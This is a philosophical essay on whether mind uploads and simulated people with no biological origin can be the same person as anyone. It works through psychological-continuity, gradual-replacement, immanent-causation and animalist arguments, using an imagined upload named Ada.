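# Personal Identity of Uploaded Minds and of Simulated People with No Biological Origin

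## The question and the cases

Mind uploading is a proposed way to run a human mind on a computer. A laboratory would record the structure and activity of someone's brain in enough detail to build and run an *emulation*, software that does what the brain did by the same internal steps. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first emulation will probably come within the next few decades, though not within the next few years. Philosophers discuss uploading now because it sharpens an old question about what it takes for someone who exists at one time to be the same person as someone who existed earlier.

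Suppose that a laboratory scans the brain of a woman called Ada when she is 60, and runs the result. The mind that wakes remembers Ada's schooldays and her long quarrel with her brother. It also remembers signing the consent form, so it knows perfectly well that it is software. When a technician asks who is there, it says "I am Ada." It is not lying, and it is not confused about what has happened. What would make the sentence true? (An *upload*, here, is a mind that runs as software from a scan of a particular human brain, and the *original* is the biological human who had that brain.)

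The upload's sincerity does not settle the matter, and neither, so far, do its memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates the question of how we find out who someone is from the question of what makes her that person. If a criminal left fingerprints just like yours, a court may rightly conclude that you are the criminal. But those fingerprints are not what makes you who you are, since you could survive without any fingers and a stranger could have matching prints. Ada's memories might likewise be only good evidence in ordinary life, or they might be part of what makes someone Ada. A case that goes back to Bernard Williams shows how hard it is to tell. Someone erases Charlie's memories and gives him accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. The man who wakes up might be Fawkes, or he might be Charlie with new memories. His memories suggest that he is Fawkes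 and his body suggests that he is Charlie, and we cannot decide which evidence should count for more until we know what makes someone the person he is.

### Ben, Cal and other people in simulations

Ada's upload has a human predecessor it could be identical with. The rest of this report also discusses two people who have no such predecessor.

Ben grew up inside a simulation. He learned to walk in a simulated flat, broke his wrist at nine falling off a simulated wall, and remembers both his parents, who are also software. All of this happened to him in the simulation. Cal's makers started him last week as a man of 40 who seems to remember a fishing village, a first job and a divorce, but nobody, biological or simulated, ever lived through any of it.

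Both are *software-born*, meaning that they do not derive from any particular biological human. Their psychology can still be recognisably human. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) points out in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that a simulated person can be humanlike without copying any actual human being, and need only simulate "a way that a human being might have been."

Cal's case is the harder of the two to set up. Chalmers, writing about people who seem to remember places that their simulation does not contain, observes that even fake memories have to come from somewhere. The obvious source is a simulation of the remembered people and places, and he finds it hard to see how stock images and hired actors could supply vivid memories of close friends and family. If Cal's makers had used such a simulation, a simulated man might really have gone through the divorce, and Cal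 would have inherited his memory of it. In this case, by stipulation, they instead wrote Cal's past as a novelist would, though whether anyone could do that in enough detail is an open question.

Ben and Cal differ from people who merely visit a simulation. In *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, a Nautilus extract from his book *Reality+*, Chalmers uses "sim" for anyone whose sensory inputs come from a simulation and whose actions affect it. Some sims are *biosims*, biological beings outside the simulation who connect to it. Neo in *The Matrix* is one, because his body lies in a pod while his senses receive a computer-generated city. Others are *pure sims*, who exist wholly within the simulation, brains included, as Agent Smith does in the same film. Ben is a pure sim, so there is no biological brain outside the simulation with his thoughts in it. If he were a biosim, there would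 be such a brain, and questions about his identity would be much like questions about anyone's.

Whether Ada's upload is a pure sim depends on where it lives. If it lives in a virtual town, it is a pure sim by Chalmers's definition, as Ben is. If it operates a robot body in an ordinary street, its inputs come from the ordinary world and it is not in a simulation at all. The term "pure sim" therefore describes where someone lives and what kind of brain they have, but not where they came from. Ada's upload differs from Ben in origin, so Ben and Cal need the narrower term "software-born".

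### Being alike and being one

The phrase "same person" is ambiguous. Friends who visit the upload might find it colder than Ada used to be and say that she is a different person now. They would mean that her character has changed, which assumes that the upload is still Ada. The question here is whether it is. Philosophers call this a question of *numerical identity*, of whether Ada and the upload are one thing or two, and they contrast it with *qualitative identity*, which is exact likeness.

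Personal identity and likeness can each occur without the other. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), a woman of fifty looks and thinks very little like the ten-year-old in an old photograph, yet we may judge without hesitation that she is that girl. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin whose brain and body duplicate his own molecule for molecule, and who has all his qualities, including the same conscious states. They are still two people. Chalmers would survive if only the twin were killed, but if only Chalmers were killed, he would be dead, even if the twin's survival were some consolation to him beforehand.

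Chalmers concludes that having the same organisation does not guarantee being the same person, although he believes that organisation does guarantee consciousness. On his view, a simulated conscious mind is conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet. The twin case shows that personal identity does not follow the same rule. Even if the scan of Ada is perfect, the match alone cannot make "I am Ada" true.

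This proves less against the upload than it may appear to. The twin's memories need only match Chalmers's, not come from him, whereas Ada's upload has her memories because a machine read them off her brain. So the twin refutes the view that likeness alone is sufficient, but not the view that likeness must also have the right history. The same goes for Eric Olson's comparison with the Rosetta stone in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. A replica could match the stone down to its finest atomic structure and would still be a second object, made today, whereas masons cut the original in the second century BC. That is true of stones, but the two sides disagree about whether a person can only be copied, as a stone is, or can move by being copied.

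### Ways of uploading

The history behind an upload varies with the procedure, and Ada's case comes in several versions accordingly.

In *destructive uploading* the scan destroys the brain, so Ada's brain is gone before her upload exists. Chalmers describes a form in which technicians freeze the brain and work through it layer by layer. They record where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect, then load the record into a computer model that reproduces how neurons behave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in laboratories that work on small animals. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain. They then fix the tissue chemically, extract it, and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section, programs align the images and trace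 the outline of every neuron, and people correct the tracing errors. Modellers then choose equations for the neurons and synapses and tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings. The recordings matter because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly or how fast the cells respond.

*Gradual uploading* replaces the brain piece by piece. In Chalmers's method, a tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour, and learns which other neurons it connects to. When the imitation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps passing the work on to a computer by radio, and the process repeats until every neuron has been replaced. Olson describes a coarser version that replaces one small portion of the brain at a time. Halfway through, some of Ada's mental activity would take place in her skull and some in a machine across the room. Olson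 is not sure that this makes sense, though he thinks it should be possible if all-at-once uploading is. If the replacement parts work as the old ones did, Ada could be awake and talking the whole time.

*Nondestructive uploading* leaves the original unharmed. The devices could record what each neuron does without displacing it, or a scanner could read the living brain from outside, as functional magnetic resonance imaging does now, but in enough detail to show individual neurons and synapses. When Chalmers wrote, he did not expect such a scanner soon. Olson imagines that the procedure might be like an MRI scan for Ada. She goes home afterward while the upload wakes, and two people now sincerely say "I am Ada."

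*Reconstructive uploading* assembles a mind from records, without needing an intact brain. Chalmers's list of possible records includes old brain scans and medical data, genetic material, video, the person's writings, and the testimony of people who knew her. He thinks it possible that a superintelligent AI could get close to a working duplicate this way, since human brains have a common structure and even limited information would rule out a great deal. An example from Zanichelli and colleagues, a language model trained on one person's diary, gives some reason for caution. The model may reproduce her style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, so when someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none.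 Zanichelli and colleagues call the model a *simulation* rather than an emulation because it matches the outputs without reproducing the inner causes. Chalmers has much richer records in mind, and the difficulty shrinks as the records improve. Wherever the records have gaps, however, a reconstructed Ada would have an invented past, and to that extent she would resemble Cal.

### Three questions

Someone considering uploading wants to know whether she will survive it. Chalmers divides this into two questions: whether the upload will be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it, and whether it will be the same person as the original. In that essay he sets aside a third question, what other people owe to the upload.

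A system with no experience at all is arguably not a person, and so not Ada. Establishing that the system is conscious, however, would settle very little about whether it is Ada. Olson draws a comparison with gods. Conscious, immaterial gods might exist even if it were impossible for you or me to become one. Likewise, there might be conscious people in computers even if no human being could ever become such a person. Ben's case illustrates the same point, since if he is conscious, then software can be conscious, but it doesn't follow that Ada survived her scan or that she didn't.

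What others owe to the upload depends on both. In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers says that consciousness is what matters morally, and that a conscious being should not be killed arbitrarily or made to suffer. If he is right, that protection covers Ada's upload, Ben and Cal on the same terms. But Ada also had a house, a husband and an unpaid loan. A claim to the house seems to require some connection with Ada, perhaps identity with her, since Ben is conscious and has no claim to it. Comparing the upload with people who never had an original helps separate these two kinds of obligation. Whatever we owe to Ben, we owe to him because of what he is and what has happened in his own life. If we owe the upload something further on account of Ada's sixty years, it must have inherited that claim from her.

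The sections on identity assume that the upload is conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness reject this assumption, while Chalmers defends it with an argument about replacing neurons one at a time. Without this assumption, there would be little dispute over whether the upload is Ada.

The dispute about it is largely over two relations. Someone is *psychologically continuous* with an earlier person if an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits links the two, with earlier states causing later ones in the right way. A thing is *materially continuous* over a period if, at every moment in that period, some of the matter that makes up the thing also made it up shortly before. Metabolism replaces nearly all of a human being's atoms over the years, but never all at once. Ada at 60 therefore had both relations to the girl she was at ten, and her family never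 had to ask which one made her the same person.

Destructive uploading raises the question of identity directly, because the upload has Ada's memories and plans but none of her matter. It has those memories and plans because she had them, so it is psychologically continuous with her if a scanner and a computer file count as the right way for one mental state to cause another. Gradual uploading is harder to classify because each replacement leaves nearly all of the existing system in place, and the last of Ada's neurons may be replaced months after the first.

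## The case that the upload is the same person

Ada's upload has none of her matter, so if it is Ada, it must be Ada because of her mind. Many defenders of this idea still begin with an example from Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A prince's soul, carrying the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thinks everyone can see that the resulting person is the prince and is responsible only for what the prince did, although the neighbours would still think he was the cobbler and only he would know otherwise. But he isn't the same *man* as the prince, because Locke uses "man" for a living human animal, and the cobbler's body is still the same animal as before.

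The soul matters less in this story than it seems to. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and it remains the same person over time because its present consciousness takes in its earlier thoughts and actions. It doesn't matter whether the same soul or the same matter does the thinking throughout. Changing substance would no more make a person two people than changing clothes makes a man two men. Locke writes that the self is a conscious thinking thing, "whatever substance made up of". If he is right, Ada's upload is the same person as Ada, though not the same human animal.

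Locke also says, at the start of the same chapter, that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. This seems to count against the upload being Ada, since she began sixty years ago and the program began to run this morning. Locke's defender can reply that only the machine's activity began this morning, and that Ada has moved into the machine. The reply works only if a person can change all her matter at once. Locke believes that a person can but an animal cannot. For the same man (the human animal) to continue, he says, the body must be "not shifted all at once". Much of the disagreement about uploading is about whether people are exempt from this requirement.

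Locke's account cannot be right as it stands, because people forget things. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says he put on his shirt that morning but cannot remember doing so. Thomas Reid made a related point in 1785 with the story of an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The young officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten it. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible if "is" means numerical identity.

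### Direct connections and overlapping chains

Parfit repairs the account by counting other psychological links as well as memory, and by letting the links form chains. A *direct connection* holds between Ada on Tuesday and Ada on Monday if she remembers something she experienced on Monday, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or trait she had then. *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of any number of these connections, from one to several thousand. Parfit calls it *strong* when the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. He defines psychological continuity as the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

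He needs the chains because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), but strong connectedness is not. Ada at 60 is strongly connected to herself the day before, and the same is true of each earlier day back to when she was 40, yet she remembers very little of any particular day from that year. Continuity can hold even when few direct connections remain, so it can connect Ada at 60 to Ada at ten, and Reid's general to the boy.

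According to Parfit's *Psychological Criterion*, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched, as it would if two later people were both continuous with the earlier one in this way. On this view, personal identity consists only in meeting these conditions.

A good scan would make Ada's upload psychologically continuous with her. Suppose technicians scan her on Monday evening and start the program on Tuesday. The upload remembers Monday about as well as Ada would have after a night's sleep, and it has her plans for the week, her opinions and her temper. It is therefore strongly connected to Ada on Monday, and through her it is continuous with every earlier stage of her life. A bad scan would preserve fewer of these connections, and it is hard to say how few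 would be too few. Parfit says only that half the usual number is enough, so his definition would leave the matter open if a scan preserved 40 per cent.

### Why mental continuity might be enough

Arguments for the psychological view rarely go beyond imaginary cases and what philosophers and their students feel like saying about them, as Olson (2002), in *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?*, complains. The exception he examines is Sydney Shoemaker. Shoemaker does have an imaginary case, in which surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and Shoemaker (2004), in *Brown-Brownson revisited*, describes it as an update of the prince and the cobbler. But he also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the case. It starts from the idea that what a mental state does is part of what it is. Low blood sugar typically causes hunger, and hunger leads someone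 who believes there is food in front of her to eat it, unless she has a competing goal. In outline, and put in terms of Ada, the argument that Olson reconstructs runs:

1. It is part of the nature of many mental states that they combine with other mental states of the same subject to produce characteristic later states and behaviour.
2. Those later states and that behaviour belong to the same subject too. Ada's hunger makes Ada eat, not her husband.
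3. So anyone whose later states come from Ada's present states in the characteristic way is Ada.

The first premise is weaker than *functionalism*, the theory that such causes and effects are the whole nature of a mental state. *Functionalism and personal identity* (1998) similarly argues, from functionalism itself, that continuity of function without branching is sufficient for being the same person. This leaves open whether such continuity is also necessary, but the argument about Ada would need only that it be sufficient.

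Suppose, then, that Ada meant to telephone her brother on Friday and end their quarrel, and that on Friday the upload telephones him. If the call is the characteristic effect of her intention, Ada made the call. An opponent will answer that her intention has caused someone else to call, as it would have if she had left her husband a note asking him to do it. Shoemaker's argument cannot settle this. It applies only to effects that come about in the characteristic way, and whether a scanner and a computer file are such a way is precisely what the two sides dispute. (Olson rejects the argument for other reasons, among them that it would leave no living organism with a mind.)

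Shoemaker once held that a person could survive a very similar procedure, the *brain-state transfer*, in which a machine reads the states of one brain and imposes them on another. According to *Shoemaker's Problem of Too Many Thinkers*, he later stopped believing that a person could survive this without the original brain. On his later view, Brown could still survive his transplant, but it is hard to see how Ada could survive a destructive scan.

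### The right kind of cause

Parfit distinguishes three versions of his criterion. The *Narrow* version requires the normal cause, the *Wide* version accepts any reliable cause, and the *Widest* version accepts any cause. To show why the cause might matter, he describes a climber who falls and is knocked unconscious just after hearing his companion shout something. The companion later tells him what the words were, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing them. But people never recover their last few experiences before such a blow, so his apparent memory, though accurate, must come from the companion's report, and we should not call it remembering.

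The normal cause of memory involves the continued existence of the brain, so on the Narrow version an upload from a destructive scan is not Ada, however good its memories are. Whether a gradual upload is Ada depends on whether an organ full of artificial neurons can still be her brain. Parfit's remarks about physical objects leave some room for that. A wooden ship repaired in harbour over fifty years may end up with none of its original timbers and still be the same ship.

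On the Wide version, the scanned upload is Ada if the scanner is reliable. Parfit's example is a *teletransporter*. It records the state of every cell in a traveller's body on Earth, destroys the body, and sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica is the traveller on the Wide and Widest versions, but someone else on the Narrow one. The Wide and Widest versions differ only when the machinery is unreliable. If Ada's scanner ruined 999 brains in every thousand and happened to work on hers, her upload would be Ada on the Widest version alone.

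A mind that engineers reconstruct from records is harder to classify. Some of its apparent memories of Ada's childhood would have come from her friends' testimony, much as the climber's came from his companion. These memories trace back to things that happened to Ada, which satisfies the Widest version and, if the records are very full, perhaps the Wide one. Anything the engineers guessed does not trace back to her, and even a correct guess would not be her memory on any version.

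Our ordinary use of the word "remember" favours the Narrow version, but that is a weak reason to think that Ada's survival requires a normal cause. Parfit imagines artificial eyes that send the same patterns through the optic nerve as natural eyes do. Someone might insist that their owner doesn't really see, but he would have something just as good, both for finding out what is in front of him and for enjoying the view. Parfit concludes that we need not choose between the versions, because he thinks that what an abnormal cause preserves is as good as identity. That is a claim about what is worth wanting, so a person who wants to know whether the upload's "I am Ada" is true still has to choose.

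Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the bodily transfers philosophers already discuss. If so, anyone who thinks a person can travel by teletransporter should also accept that a person can survive destructive uploading, provided the upload is conscious. This may not persuade people who think Ada's brain has to continue. Chalmers offers them an argument that starts from a case in which her brain seems to continue.

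### One per cent a month

Chalmers supposes that a silicon circuit replaces 1 per cent of someone's brain and does exactly what the old part did. A month later another circuit replaces another 1 per cent, and so on for 100 months. If Ada starts at 60, the last biological part goes when she is 68, supposing that she is still there. Chalmers assumes that the system is conscious in the same way throughout. Call the system after n months Ada(n), so that Ada(0) is Ada before anyone has touched her brain. Then:

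1. For every n from 0 to 99, Ada(n+1) is the same person as Ada(n).
2. If that is so, Ada(100) is the same person as Ada.
3. So Ada(100) is the same person as Ada.

The second premise only applies the transitivity of identity a hundred times. An opponent therefore has to reject the first premise and hold that Ada ceased to exist in some month when 1 per cent of her biological brain was replaced with a working substitute. Chalmers then divides that month's replacement into smaller ones, down to single neurons, and the opponent has to say that one of those was fatal. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people all the time without their knowing it.

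Chalmers makes the case stronger by supposing that the patient is conscious during the whole procedure. He reasons from an unbroken stream of consciousness to a surviving person:

1. Replacing a neuron or a small group of neurons does not interrupt consciousness, so consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next.
2. If it is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout the procedure.
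3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness throughout.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness throughout, the original person survives throughout.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which says that an unbroken stream of consciousness is sufficient for survival. If it were also necessary, dreamless sleep would kill us, and Locke had already said that such gaps have no bearing on personal identity. So even if a destructive scan breaks Ada's stream, the break alone doesn't show that she died. Someone who thinks that Ada is essentially a living animal or a soul could deny that an unbroken stream is sufficient, since it might pass from one subject to another with nothing in the experience to reveal it. Chalmers allows that one could deny any of the four steps but thinks it uncomfortable to do so. He calls continuity of consciousness extremely strong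 grounds for saying that a person has continued, which falls short of proof.

Chalmers then shortens the eight years over which Ada's neurons are replaced. If she survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why she would not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, with devices still taking over her neurons one at a time. At the limit, all her neurons are replaced at once. Chalmers therefore argues that since Ada survives gradual uploading, she survives instant uploading too. He admits that the argument from consciousness is weaker for very fast uploading, because large parts of the brain change from one moment to the next.

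### What small steps can prove

Arguments of this form are often distrusted. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but if you keep doing it, you end up with a single grain, which is not a heap. An opponent can say that Ada likewise does not survive the hundred months, even though no single month kills her.

The opponent might explain this by saying that survival comes in degrees. Suppose that each month preserves 99 per cent of whatever survival consists in, and that the losses compound. After 100 months about 37 per cent is left. Ada(1) is then very nearly Ada and Ada(100) is mostly someone else, though little changed in any one month. (This replaces identity with some other relation, because identity does not come in degrees.) Another possibility is that in the middle months, say at Ada(50), there is no answer to whether she is still Ada. Parfit describes a club whose members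 stop meeting and which some of them start up again years later, with the same name and rules. Unless the club had a rule about such gaps, it may be neither true nor false that this is the same club, and no further fact would settle it.

Chalmers replies that we need not think Ada is fading away rather than present throughout, and that if gradual replacement kills her, the everyday replacement of matter in our brains may be gradually killing us too. This comparison is somewhat weaker than it looks, because some brain cells last a lifetime, and metabolism replaces the matter inside living cells with more matter of the same sort. Someone who believes that Ada is essentially a living thing therefore has a reason to say that the silicon takes something away from her each month, unlike ordinary metabolism.

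The comparison with heaps also has a weakness, which Wiley and Koene (2016) point out in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy* while defending a related argument. We know that the reasoning about sand goes wrong somewhere because one grain is obviously not a heap, but it is not obvious that Ada(100) is not Ada. An opponent needs a theory of what Ada is to reject that conclusion, and the objection to Chalmers then rests on the theory rather than on the similarity to the heap argument.

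He also predicts that people will come to regard gradual uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it and report that everything seems the same. He may well be right, but the confidence of Ada's friends would not be evidence that she had survived or that she hadn't. The circuits do whatever her neurons would have done, so the finished system would give the same report whether or not it was Ada.

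Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to accept that Ada survives gradual uploading but deny that she would therefore survive instant uploading. On this reply, identity passes from the old system to the new through the partly replaced brains. If owners replace a ship's planks one by one over the years, as with the ship of Theseus, it is natural to call the result the same ship, and plausibly we could still do so if the work took days or minutes. A shipyard that built an exact duplicate from fresh timber, with no partly replaced ship in between, would arguably have built a new ship. Chalmers doubts that we can settle much about people by considering ships, because which ship to call the old one seems partly a matter of how we choose to talk, while whether Ada will be alive next year does not. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, but unsure enough about destructive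 uploading that he would hesitate before going through with it.

### Whether speed makes a difference

Wiley and Koene argue that nobody is justified in trusting gradual uploading more than *scan-and-copy*, a form of destructive uploading. They assume that both procedures produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom, with billions of prosthetic neurons, rather than a program on an ordinary computer. They also consider an intermediate procedure, *instantaneous replacement*, in which the prosthetic neurons learn their functions inside the living brain, as in gradual uploading, but a master switch makes them all take over at once.

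Scan-and-copy seems to differ from instantaneous replacement mainly in how far each neuron's work moves. Even in instantaneous replacement it moves by 10 to 100 microns, because a prosthetic neuron cannot occupy the same place as the biological one. In scan-and-copy it moves across a room or further. If distance decided whether Ada survived, there would have to be either an exact distance beyond which she died, or a range in which the new brain was, say, 30 per cent Ada and 70 per cent somebody new, although its structure was the same, atom for atom, at every distance. Wiley and Koene find both ideas indefensible. They add that a line between microns and metres suspiciously fits the distances that humans can notice, and that much smaller or larger aliens might draw it elsewhere. They also calculate that the shifts add up, over billions of neurons, to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres.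 That total is less impressive than it sounds, because no neuron's work moves further than about the width of a hair.

Wiley and Koene treat speed in the same way. Replacing the brain over 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in a day means replacing a million every second. A believer in gradual uploading has to place either a sudden death or a gradual blend of two people somewhere between those speeds and the master switch. No test on the finished brain could reveal a connection between identity and speed, so Wiley and Koene think we should follow Occam's razor and not assume one. If so, either gradual replacement and scan-and-copy both preserve the person or neither does. They believe both do, but their reasoning fits equally well with the view that both kill her.

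Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends people who would accept gradual replacement but refuse the scan. He does not dispute the step about distance, but he rejects the step from instantaneous to gradual replacement. If a garage replaces your car's worn parts as they fail, you still have your car, but if the mechanics throw out every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car. If speed never mattered, these two cases would be alike, which hardly anyone believes.

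Weber argues that the speed at which a car's parts are replaced matters only through *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states, as opposed to one thing acting on another. A ball is red and round today because it was red and round yesterday. New parts can take part in this once the object has incorporated them, which takes time. In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. He measures the level of immanent causation by the share of old parts among those that bring about the object's next state. If one part changes per unit of time, then after ten units three parts are new and 97 are old, so the level is 0.97. At five parts per unit, it is 0.85. At ten per unit, it is 0.70, even though none of the original parts is left by then, because 70 of the replacements already count as old. If all the parts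 change at once, the level is zero.

In Ada's case, this means gradual replacement involves one brain, which slowly turns from tissue into silicon, while instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy each involve two. Weber adds the premise that people survive only if their mental hardware continues to exist and keeps performing its function. It follows that Ada can survive gradual replacement but not instantaneous replacement or scan-and-copy.

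Weber's argument succeeds as an answer to Wiley and Koene. They asked why speed should matter, and Weber gives a reason that we already accept for cars and trees, so Occam's razor no longer favours their view. They also need more than the fact that the two procedures have the same end product. Weber points out that causal history matters too, as it did in the case of Chalmers's twin. He concedes that his view needs either a sharp line or a blurred region somewhere between slow and instantaneous replacement. Perhaps Ada definitely survives above some level of immanent causation and becomes a borderline case below it. Ordinary objects already have such borderline cases. Weber suspects that they seem impossible for people because we imagine our own survival from the inside and cannot imagine having a borderline experience.

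How much this reassures a cautious patient depends on how long a silicon neuron takes to become part of a brain, which Weber's model does not specify. Once replacement is well under way, the level in the model equals 1 minus the ratio of this incorporation time to the total replacement time. If one second of normal firing were enough, a one-minute replacement would have a level of about 0.98, and a one-day procedure would be practically as good as a hundred-day one. If incorporation took six months, even the hundred-day procedure would end with a level of zero, and Ada would need a procedure closer in length to Chalmers's eight years.

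Weber's case against the scan is weaker than his case against Wiley and Koene, because it needs the premise that mental hardware must continue, which he acknowledges philosophers dispute. That premise is the Narrow version of the psychological view. On the Wide version, it is enough that the new mind depends reliably on Ada's. It does in all these procedures, since the prosthetic neurons learned their behaviour from her neurons and the scanner recorded her neurons. A defender of the Wide version can agree with Weber about cars and hold that people are different, as Locke thought people were different from animals.

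The hardware premise would still apply after Ada became silicon. Suppose she uploads gradually and runs on a computer for some years before the operators move her program to a new machine. None of the new hardware was ever part of the old, so by Weber's standard the move kills her, although whoever wakes up on the new machine notices nothing. People who find that hard to believe have a reason to prefer the Wide version. A firm believer in the Narrow version could accept that the move kills her and advise people who upload gradually to replace their hardware only a few components at a time.

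## The case that the upload is a new person

Weber's case against the scan depends on the premise that minds need continuing hardware. Olson rejects destructive uploading on the more general grounds that people are material things and that nobody can move a material thing by sending information about it. If he is right, the mind that wakes after Ada's scan is somebody new. It never went to school, has no brother, and is sincere but mistaken when it says "I am Ada."

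Applied to Ada, the argument runs:

1. Ada is a material thing, with no immaterial part.
2. A material thing cannot survive the replacement of all its matter at once.
3. Destructive uploading takes information from Ada's brain to a computer, but takes none of her matter there.
4. So the procedure does not move Ada, and the upload is not her.

The third premise just describes the procedure. In support of the first premise, Olson points out that we can see and touch one another, which we could not do if we were immaterial. The second premise allows an object to replace all its parts gradually, as living things do, but not all at once. A telegraph office cannot send a stone, a shoe or a dog, however full the description, because moving a material thing means moving at least some of its matter. Similarly, in an essay on life after death, Olson says he thinks that even God could not restore a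 manuscript that has burnt to ashes, and could at most make an exact replica.

Denying the first premise may not help the upload. If Ada is an immaterial soul, someone has to explain why copying her mental states should bring her soul along. Brenner (2024) doubts that copying could move anyone into a computer, whatever sort of thing we are beforehand. (Some transhumanists hold that a person is a pattern, which a brain and a computer could share.)

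The upload may still have a mind, even if it is a new person. On Olson's view, Ada's upload is in much the same position as Cal. Both started as adults who seem to remember a life they never led, though Ada really did lead the life her upload remembers. Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, states the pessimist's conclusion more harshly, calling such an upload a "self-deluded impostor". "Impostor" seems unfair, since the upload isn't trying to deceive anybody.

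### Animals and brains

The conclusion so far is only that Ada is a material thing of some kind. Olson thinks that she appears to be an animal. *Animalism* is the view that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. When Ada looks in a mirror, she sees an animal that seems to have her size, weight and temperature. A scan may leave this animal unharmed, injure it, kill it or even scatter its atoms, but it never turns the animal into information and then into part of a computer. Unlike the machine in the laboratory, this animal was once an embryo of a few dozen cells.

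A few philosophers, including Parfit in his later work, say instead that each of us is a brain, or part of one. On this view too, the upload isn't Ada, because the scanner may damage or destroy her brain but doesn't transfer any of it to the upload.

A defender of uploading might suggest that Ada is an organism now and will stop being one when she is uploaded, just as she stopped being a child. Olson replies that if a scan can move Ada but cannot move any organism, then Ada is already something other than the organism in her chair. Anyone who believes in uploading is therefore committed to the view that people today are not organisms.

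Animalists also have an argument that does not involve uploading. The organism in Ada's chair has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If Ada is something else, then two thinkers with all the same thoughts are sitting in that chair, and she cannot tell which one she is. It is simpler to say that she is the animal. Critics answer that animalists face the same problem. Ada's death will not create a new material object, so the thing that will be her corpse must already be in the chair, with the same brain as the animal. If animalists can explain why the future corpse is not a second thinker, their opponents may be able to use the same explanation for the animal.

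Most people's resistance to animalism comes from cases like Shoemaker's transplant. Suppose surgeons move Ada's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another woman's head. They leave Ada's brainstem and midbrain in her old body, which stays alive. The woman who wakes up with the cerebrum has Ada's memories and plans, and it seems natural to say that she is Ada. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, calls this the Transplant Intuition. If this intuition is correct, Ada has left the living animal behind, so she was never that animal. In Francescotti's (2021) more general version of the conflict, if we go where our brains go, and a brain is not itself an animal, then we can exist without being animals.

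Shoemaker regards this intuition as decisive against animalism, while the animalist Paul Snowdon denies that it has so much force. Other defenders of the biological view accept the intuition and change their account of organisms. In the version Weber mentions, a human organism survives as long as its brain does, because the brain sustains the capacities characteristic of its kind.

Wagner objects to using the case at all. Our concept of a person developed in a world without cerebrum transplants, and he argues that we can't rely on it to judge what would happen in a world with them. He adds that the surgery would not work as the story requires. Research on embodied cognition suggests that much of a person's psychology depends on her body, so a cerebrum in a different body would not produce quite the same mind. The immune system may also reject even a small amount of foreign brain tissue. The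 point about rejection is fairly weak, since doctors already suppress the immune system to protect other transplanted organs. The objection about our concept of a person is stronger, but it applies just as much to Parfit's teletransporter and most of the other cases that support the psychological view. It is also little help to a patient who has actually been offered a scan, because she needs to know who will wake up, rather than to test a theory against an impossible case.

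Even if the Transplant Intuition is entirely reliable, it counts against animalism much more than it supports the view that people survive uploading. The surgeons carried Ada's brain, made of her own matter, across the room. Someone who thinks Ada is her brain can say that she went with it and still deny that a scanner could have moved her anywhere. So can anyone else who thinks survival requires material continuity.

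Gäb has a different reason for doubting that we are our bodies or our brains. Following Thomas Nagel, he says he can imagine having had another body, other memories and another character, and still being himself. This is weak evidence, because people can also imagine that water is not H2O. Gäb cares whether any future experiences will be his, and we have no theory of what makes an experience belong to one subject and not another. He concludes only that nobody knows whether uploading works, but he thinks a dying patient should probably accept the offer anyway, having nothing to lose.

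### How a thing keeps itself in existence

The claim that a thing cannot survive having all its matter replaced at once needs more support than examples about telegraphs. Olson derives it from immanent causation, the relation Weber also appeals to in defending gradual replacement. On this principle, a material thing must cause itself to continue existing. Food, oxygen and medical care can help, but outside help cannot be the only cause.

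*Persistence and Divine Conservation* explains why someone might want such a condition. It seems possible for an object to cease to exist at the very moment an exact duplicate takes its place, and nobody would notice. The difference seems to be that when an object lasts, its existence at one moment is at least part of the reason it exists at the next.

The condition can rule out survival even when all the original matter is present. In Weber's example, one of Michelangelo's statues crumbles over the centuries, and someone collects every bit of the stone and arranges it exactly as before. The result is a replica, because the old statue did not sufficiently cause the new one's state. Religious materialists face the same problem. In *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, Zimmerman reports Peter van Inwagen's view that this problem is their main obstacle to believing in life after death,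 since they need this kind of causal connection between a dying body and some living body elsewhere or at another time.

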